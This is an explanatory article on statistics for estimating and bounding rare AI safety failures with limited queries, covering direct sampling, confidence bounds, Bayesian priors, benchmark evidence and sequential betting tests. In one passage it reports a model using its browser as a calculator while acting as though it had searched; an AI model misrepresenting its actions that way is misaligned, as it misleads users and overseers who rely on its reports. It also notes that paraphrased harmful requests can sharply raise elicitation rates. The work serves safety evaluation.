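# Estimating the probability of rare AI safety failures on a fixed query budget

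## Why rare failures are hard to measure on a limited number of queries

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Developers train their models to make harmful answers uncommon, then test them before release. These tests are small, with the usual evaluation set containing hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025).

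A model can receive far more queries in deployment than in testing. By mid-2025, people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By July 2026, OpenAI counted more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At that scale, a failure too rare to appear in a few thousand tests can still happen many times a day, so the developer would like to estimate how often it will happen before it first occurs.

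The target model is the model being tested. A rollout is one complete sampled reply or, when the model acts as an agent, one complete run of a task using software tools. A judge (a person, a program or another model) labels each rollout as a failure or not, using a specification that the tester fixes beforehand. The query budget is the number of rollouts the tester can sample and label.

### Three different probabilities

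People use "the probability of failure" for at least three numbers, which can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same model.

The narrowest failure probability is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the failure when the model samples a reply. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The broader probability p is the chance that a sampled reply is a failure when the prompt is drawn at random from a distribution, such as a month of traffic. This makes p the average of the prompts' elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

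The average hides a great deal. A p of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries that same small risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time and the rest never do. Real models seem to lie nearer the second case, at least in the one setting where researchers have looked exhaustively. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ran three models on every variant of some school mathematics problems. With one template, about 82% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. These are arithmetic slips and not safety failures, but harmful replies also depend heavily on wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a second model paraphrase harmful requests without any attempt at trickery. For a question about making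 someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated elicitation probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². A paraphrase with the word "belittle" raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. (An estimate as low as 10⁻¹² from about a thousand samples deserves little trust as a number. The gap is still enormous.)

Studies also differ in what they treat as random. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and let the reply vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, choose the prompt at random and have the model always pick its most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one reply. Probabilities from the two designs are not comparable.

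The last of the three numbers is the chance of at least one failure in N uses. If the uses are independent, each one passes without failure with probability 1 − p, all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one failure in N uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of N uses has probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure is close to the expected number of failures, Np, when Np is well below 1. The two differ at larger values of Np. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a million uses, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%, because some sets of a million uses contain two or three failures and others contain none. Which number matters depends on the harm. A developer cares about the expected number of rude replies, but the chance of at least one failure is the better measure for help with a weapon, where a single case may be a catastrophe.

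### Finding, estimating and bounding

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft met this problem before language models did, and their vocabulary carries over. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate falsification, which means finding any case in which the system fails, from estimating the probability that it fails. (They also list the search for the most likely failure, a more demanding form of falsification.)

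Finding a failure proves only that the failure probability p is above zero. Most red teaming, in which testers or other models search for prompts that break the target, provides only this kind of proof. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search succeeds by moving towards prompts that work, without tracking how often anyone would send them. A red team's 30% success rate is therefore the failure rate on its own prompts, not the failure rate in ordinary use.

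Bounding the failure probability p is different from falsification and estimation. An upper confidence bound is a limit, computed from the test results, that falls below p in at most a stated share of repeated tests, usually 5%. It can be useful when no estimate is possible, because a decision to release a model may require only assurance that p is below some threshold. If a test of 10,000 rollouts finds no failures, it falsifies nothing, and its estimate of p is 0, which nobody should believe. It still gives an upper bound on p of about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

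### The arithmetic of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is direct sampling, which means drawing n prompts from the distribution of interest, sampling one reply to each, having the judge label the replies, and dividing the number of failures k by n. The estimate k/n is right on average, but its spread makes rare failures hard to measure.

Each label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p). The mean of n independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that. For a rare event the standard error means little until one compares it with p itself. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

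relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When the failure probability p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n rollouts. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however many rollouts it takes to collect them.

Suppose the true failure probability is p = 10⁻⁵ and a tester can run 10,000 labelled rollouts. The expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 9.5%. More than 90% of testers would therefore see no failures and estimate the probability as zero. A tester who saw one failure would estimate 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. No possible result gives an estimate close to the true probability, even though the estimates average to it. At this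 failure rate, a billion uses a day would produce about 10,000 failures daily.

| Labelled rollouts (p = 10⁻⁵) | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically certain | 10% |

Kim and colleagues do the same calculation and also get ten million. Wu and Hilton observe that when the failure probability p is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample mean is almost always 0, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

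The formula also assumes a fresh prompt for every rollout. Splitting the 10,000 rollouts into 100 replies to each of 100 prompts is equivalent if every prompt is equally likely to produce a failure. But if one prompt in 100,000 causes all the failures, the chance of drawing at least one such prompt is 9.5% with 10,000 prompts and only 0.1% with 100.

With a lot of traffic, a developer can measure fairly rare failures by direct sampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations from earlier models, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. The analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations. In one kind of misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This occurred in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate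 of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about 35 cases, enough for direct sampling to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 17%. Rarer failures are harder to measure. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, three times the rate in the example above. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The expected number of cases there is again 0.1, and the chance of seeing at least one is again 9.5%.

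### What 10,000 replies to the same prompt reveal

This difficulty matters only if well-trained models have rare failures, and Angell and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. They added no jailbreak (special wording meant to defeat the model's training). Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, and 10,000 times with random sampling. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

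| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five, went from one failing request to more than fifty. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test but end ten points apart, so the usual single-reply evaluation can miss a real difference between models.

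The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of 10,000 replies is harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of replies. Even a request with an elicitation probability of just 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of being counted. The two columns also differ in decoding method as well as number of tries, and greedy decoding can miss a failure that random sampling would produce one time in five. The count also depends on the judge, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself put most requests in the column. Still, the differences between models are hard to explain by judge error alone, since the judge and threshold were the same for all of them. Many of these requests evidently have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

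### What the tester can see

Some methods can estimate rare failure probabilities with fewer queries than this arithmetic requires, but most of them need more information than the model's replies. In the standard terms, which Corso and colleagues use, a white-box method works from a description of the system's internals, a black-box method works only from inputs and outputs, and grey-box methods lie between. They add that a large neural network is in practice a black box even to someone who has all its weights (the numbers learned in training), because nobody can reason through billions of them. A finer division is more useful for language models.

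- **Text only.** The tester sends prompts and reads replies. Direct sampling needs nothing more. Kim and colleagues also work at this level, by shifting which prompts they send, though they need to know exactly how likely each prompt was in the first place. So do Eshra and colleagues, who build an artificial distribution of prompts with the help of a separate model. They present the resulting probabilities as a common yardstick for comparing models and not as estimates of what happens in deployment.
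- **Token probabilities.** Some interfaces report how likely the model was to write each token. Jones and colleagues use this to compute the probability of one particular harmful answer in a single pass through the model, with no sampling at all. That is very cheap, but a model can give the same harmful information in countless other words. Estimating the chance of *any* useful harmful answer sent them back to repeated sampling, for which text suffices.
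- **Activations or weights.** Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on its way to each token. Wu and Hilton's methods read them, or use gradients, which measure how the output would change with small changes to the input. Angell and colleagues alter the activations to make the model less inclined to refuse.
- **A second checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. A version from before safety training, or one that somebody has fine-tuned to misbehave, can supply the failures that the target model almost never produces.

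Access to prompts matters as well. Williams and colleagues used recent conversations with real users, the best possible source, which they note only AI developers have. When they tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were still informative but less accurate. An outside auditor with text-only access and public prompts therefore has the fewest methods available and the worst sample to use them on.

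### When the budget is too small to see a failure

A tester with 10,000 rollouts will probably see no failures if the true rate is one in 100,000. The cautious approach is to report only an upper bound on the failure rate, perhaps with a stopping rule that ends the test once the evidence is good enough. Advocates of active testing would instead use the same budget on cases that a surrogate, a low-compute predictor of failure, marks as risky.

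Other researchers change what they sample. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, as do Kim and colleagues. This method draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, then reweights each failure by how likely it was under the original distribution. Eshra and colleagues use splitting, which reaches the failure through a series of milder, more frequent events and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Wu and Hilton also try estimating the probability without observing any failures, by fitting a curve to the model's internal numbers and calculating the probability from the curve's tail. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment.

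Sceptics can argue that these methods don't help if the substitute distribution or the surrogate misses the kind of failure that matters, or if the judge's mistakes outnumber the failures. There is also a dispute about whether a few thousand queries can ever support a guarantee about events this rare, or only an estimate that rests on assumptions that can't be tested with those same queries.

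## Counting failures in random tests

The most cautious way to use 10,000 rollouts is to sample directly and claim only what the count of failures supports. The tester doesn't need a theory about where the failures lie. Each fresh rollout fails with probability p whether or not failures cluster in a few prompts, so the count follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

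The tester must draw the prompts independently from the right distribution and label the replies correctly. The tester must also fix the number of rollouts beforehand, unless a special stopping rule allows otherwise.

### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a test of n rollouts produces no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

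(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit one of their examples. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye had caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old dye's known risk, so 167 patients without a reaction are too few to show that the new dye is no worse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons reporting operations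 with no deaths, and consider it good enough for more than 30 patients.

If 10,000 rollouts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times the true rate of 10⁻⁵ in the running example. At a billion uses a day, the developer could conclude only that there are at most 300,000 failures a day, when the real number is 10,000. A better formula would not close much of that gap, because 10,000 rollouts are nearly as likely to produce no failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹.

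The same reasoning works when failures do occur, and statisticians had it long before 1983. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to set limits on a proportion from any count, and printed charts for planning the sample size. If the tester sees k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would be 5% likely:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

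Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rollouts fail. When k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean test. For larger k, software can solve the equation.

| Failures in 10,000 rollouts | Estimate (k/n) | 95% upper bound | Bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | undefined |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 |
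| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.2 |

Statisticians call these bounds exact because they fall below the true p in at most 5% of tests, whatever p is. Some regulators require exact bounds, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). One-sided and two-sided bounds are not directly comparable. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper bound for a test with no failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

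### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

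Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether a statistical model could shorten the wait. One approach is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers fix bugs and extend the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. According to the fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

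Redundancy can lower the predicted failure rate, but the prediction depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Checking independence requires measuring these joint failures, which are themselves rare. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment on less reliable programs, where joint failures were common enough to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

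One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are hard for every version, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. The same caution applies to multiplying a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of a separate output filter, because a request worded strangely enough to get past one may well get past the other.

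*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the clean-test equation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If driverless cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

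Requiring a clean test can also fail systems that should pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of finishing the 275 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a developer who needs 300,000 clean rollouts to show that p is below 10⁻⁵ can count on getting them only if p is far below 10⁻⁵.

A tester can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and much faster than in real use, which is an advantage over testing aircraft. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. That leaves doubt about the software that runs the tests and about whatever decides that an output is correct, which for a language model is the judge. They also objected to readers who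 said they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

### What prior evidence adds

A confidence bound leaves out everything the tester knew before the test. In a Bayesian analysis, the tester begins with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. The prior is usually a beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior is about as informative as having already seen a failures in a + b rollouts. After r failures in n new rollouts, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with mean (a + r)/(a + b + n).

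A tester who wants to assume nothing might choose the prior Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly between 0 and 1. After 10,000 clean rollouts, p then has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), or 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost the same limit as the rule of three gives. But Beta(½, ½), an equally standard way to express ignorance, gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the limit approaches zero as both parameters do. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, and that testers should write down what they actually believe. For the new dye, they set the prior mean at the old dye's risk of 0.15%, with 95% belief that the new risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the same 167 patients give a limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

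The choice of prior can therefore strongly affect the conclusion, and the tester has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much prior belief an ambitious conclusion requires. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer now gives it a 50% chance of lasting another million. That observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points. An observer with the closest thing to no prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini could construct would give the program a 50% chance of lasting only another 1,000 hours.

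A developer's record with earlier models provides only limited prior evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past product as one trial of the development process. If all n previous products met the target and the observer started from ignorance, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities.

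The upper bound, whether or not it is calculated with a prior, is the wrong number for some decisions. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negatives. Using the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the mean false-positive rate from their Bayesian analysis gives 5.3%. The cautious, higher rate made a false alarm seem more likely and the disorder less likely. A developer forecasting the expected number of failures should likewise use the mean of the distribution, and keep the upper limit for deciding whether p is below a threshold.

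### How far a clean benchmark should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, carries this arithmetic over to safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of prompts on which developers compare models. Kaur belongs to APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The analysis concerns someone who is undecided between two rates: p for an unsafe model, and rp for an acceptable one, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

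Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two candidate failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run on AdvBench gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe should lower it to about 43%. In the running example, with candidate rates of 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10,000 clean rollouts would lower it from 50% to only 49%.

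To reduce the odds by a chosen factor, the tester sets Λ₀ to a threshold τ and solves for n, which gives n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). Some of Kaur's results for r = ½ follow.

| Purpose of the clean result | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Put the 95% upper bound at p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
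| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the tester needs evidence that reduces the odds of it being unsafe a hundredfold.

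Kaur also solves the formula for p. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem, but the boundary depends heavily on the inputs. The OpenAI simulation that Williams and colleagues describe covered 1.3 million conversations, and that many independent trials would lower the boundary to about 10⁻⁶. Comparing p with a tenth of p, instead of a half, would lower the original boundary to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Counting borderline replies as failures raises p and can lift a category of harm above the boundary, but the tester is then measuring a broader kind of failure. For failures below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

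Kaur's audit covers eight public test suites, with 250 to 2,100 items each. At 95% confidence, no failures in 520 prompts puts the failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174, and no failures in 2,100, the largest suite, puts it below 0.14%, or one in 701. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a run with no failures to exclude a 1% failure rate at that confidence level, but none could exclude a rate of one in a thousand. These bounds depend only on the number of items. The 2,100-item suite consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, so a run with no failures on either would provide little evidence about harmful replies.

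Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Repetition within a benchmark makes this worse, because benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template and the model tends to treat them alike. In Kaur's illustration, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

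Kaur finds that a benchmark run with no failures can be stronger evidence about a model's safety than a run with one. With 520 prompts, this happens when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. If the unsafe rate is 1%, for example, an unsafe model would produce five failures on average and an acceptable one between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either average, so it also favours the acceptable model, but less strongly than no failures would. For rare harms, one failure is much stronger evidence than none.

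The most useful part of the analysis concerns red teaming. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chance that a whole testing campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Suppose those chances are 90% and 10%. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same at a failure rate of one in a thousand. But if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way. The value of a test therefore depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, and a high attack success rate alone doesn't show that.

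Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the formula. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to be unsafe. Measuring the second is even harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A hundred prompts that an expert adapts one after another count as a single trial. The campaign distinguishes between two hypotheses about the model but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

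### The cost of assuming so little

The cost of direct sampling is proportional to 1/p. At one cent per labelled rollout, a bound of 10⁻⁵ would cost $3,000, a bound of 10⁻⁷ $300,000, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ $30 million. At a dollar per agent run, these totals would be a hundred times as high. Every rollout must also finish without a failure. If one fails and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the earlier rollouts came from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, where a bad repair can do unlimited damage and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

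Defenders of counting reply that methods needing fewer queries rely on more assumptions, for instance that a substitute distribution reaches every important kind of failure or that a trend continues. Butler and Finelli add that experiments on unreliable systems can disprove such an assumption but cannot confirm it for very reliable ones, because checking it there takes as much testing as the assumption was supposed to save.

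That is a strong argument against treating an estimate made with fewer queries as a guarantee, but a weaker one against making the estimate at all. Whether any method can give a guarantee with fewer than about 1/p queries is a separate dispute. A figure within a factor of three of the truth would be far more useful to a developer than a bound thirty times too high. Random testing can show that such a figure is much too high, but it can easily miss one that is too low. If a method puts p at 10⁻³, a run of 10,000 queries with no failures refutes it, since the tester should have seen about ten. If the method puts p at 10⁻⁸ when the truth is 10⁻⁵, the same run will usually still produce no failures and appear to confirm the estimate.

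## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

A tester who plans 30,000 rollouts often knows the result long before the last one. If the first thousand contain twenty failures, the model will fail the test whatever happens in the other 29,000. A test that allows no failures also has to reject a good model that happens to fail once near the end, even though a longer test might have cleared it.

Advocates of sequential testing also sample every prompt at random from the distribution of interest and count failures, but they use the results so far to decide when to stop. It is hard to do this without raising the error rate above the promised 5%.

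### Why an ordinary bound fails under repeated checking

The exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of rollouts beforehand. Suppose a model's failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁴, so certifying it as below 10⁻⁴ would be wrong. The ordinary 95% bound falls to 10⁻⁴ after 29,956 rollouts with no failures. This model gets that far without failing 5% of the time, which is the maximum error rate under the guarantee. But a tester who has seen one failure by then can continue to about 47,400 rollouts, where the bound for a single failure also reaches 10⁻⁴. Each further failure delays the next chance to certify the model but doesn't remove it, so the total probability of wrongly certifying the model exceeds 5%.

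| Failures so far | Rollouts at which the ordinary bound reaches 10⁻⁴ | Chance of a wrong certificate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 5.0% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 7.6% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 9.4% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 10.8% |

Each bound alone errs 5% of the time, but this tester uses the first one that comes out favourably. The same thing happens with p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups with no real difference between them. Checking 100 times at the usual 5% threshold gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies,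 compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated checking.

### Wald's test between two rates

Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester names an unacceptable failure rate q and a lower rate p₁ that would be fine. After n rollouts with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

L = (p₁/q)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − q)]^(n−k).

It measures how much more probable the results are at the rate p₁ than at the rate q. (Kaur's ratio for a clean benchmark is the same quantity upside down, computed once at the end.) The tester updates L after every rollout and follows three rules:

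- certify the model if L reaches (1 − β)/α;
- reject it if L falls to β/(1 − α);
- otherwise draw another rollout.

Here α is roughly the chance of certifying a model that fails at rate q, and β the chance of rejecting one that fails at rate p₁. If both are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Using 20 and 1/20 instead keeps each error probability at or below 5%.

No test with the same error rates needs fewer rollouts on average than Wald's test when the true failure rate is one of the two being compared. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents. By the paper's formulas, telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 54 runs on average, with error rates of 5% and 10%. A fixed-size test needs about twice as many. The saving is smaller for rare failures than for these failure rates of 10% and 20%.

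### Testing by betting

Statisticians now usually explain the test as a game. A gambler starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that p is at least q. Before each rollout the gambler chooses a stake λ, and afterwards the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − X),

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A clean rollout therefore earns a little and a failure costs a lot. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(q − p), which is never above 1, so no choice of stakes makes money on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence a supermartingale: given everything so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present one.

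By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and quits on reaching 20 can't average more than 1 unit at quitting, so they reach 20 at most one time in twenty. The bound covers the whole game, so the guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning the tester can check the total after every rollout and stop at any moment.

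Wald's ratio is the result of one particular stake, λ = (q − p₁)/(q(1 − q)). Take q = 10⁻⁴, p₁ = 10⁻⁵ and a 5% error rate. Each clean rollout then multiplies the money by about 1.00009, and each failure divides it by ten. Without failures the gambler reaches 20 units after

ln 20 / 0.000090005 ≈ 33,300 rollouts,

compared with 29,956 for the fixed-size test. Each failure adds ln 10 / 0.000090005, or about 25,600 rollouts.

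The fixed-size test is equivalent to a gambler staking everything on every bet. This reaches 20 units fastest, but a single failure leaves nothing to bet with. Smaller stakes take longer to reach 20 units but let the gambler continue after a failure.

| Share of the money lost at each failure | Clean rollouts needed | Added by each failure | Average needed if p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29,956 | can never certify | 26% of tests never certify |
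| 99% | 30,300 | 46,500 | 56,600 |
| 90% | 33,300 | 25,600 | 44,700 |
| 50% | 59,900 | 13,900 | 69,600 |

The 90% stake has the lowest average because it is best for a true rate of 10⁻⁵. A wrong guess about the true rate can lengthen the test or prevent certification, but it can't break the guarantee, which holds for any stake. The tester may change the stake between rollouts, as long as each choice comes before the next label. With the 90% stake, if p is above about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, the gains from clean rollouts between failures are typically too small to make up for the losses, and the money tends to shrink over a long test. A model with p = 5 × 10⁻⁵ may therefore never pass, although it meets the target.

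The game tests a single value of q. To get a bound, the tester plays it against every possible q and keeps the values whose bets haven't reached 20 units. The ranges that remain after each rollout form a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability every one of them contains the true p. After 10,000 clean rollouts, the 90% stake gives an upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, slightly above the fixed-sample bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The gap is wider after three failures in 10,000 rollouts, when the upper bound is 1.1 × 10⁻³ and the fixed-sample bound is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴.

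Zhou and colleagues treat Wald's ratio as the simplest e-process. An e-process is a measure of evidence that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality applies to every e-process.

### A valid bound can still be useless for rare failures

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, has a model answer one question repeatedly until a bound shows that its rate of invalid answers is below a chosen limit. The bound, intended to hold at every n, is

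k/n + √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the permitted error rate. With no failures and δ = 5%, bringing it down to 10⁻⁴ takes about 350 million rollouts, more than 10,000 times as many as the bet needs.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each label lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for a variance of 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, the true variance is about 10⁻⁴, or 2,500 times smaller. As a result, the number of rollouts grows roughly as 1/q² instead of 1/q.

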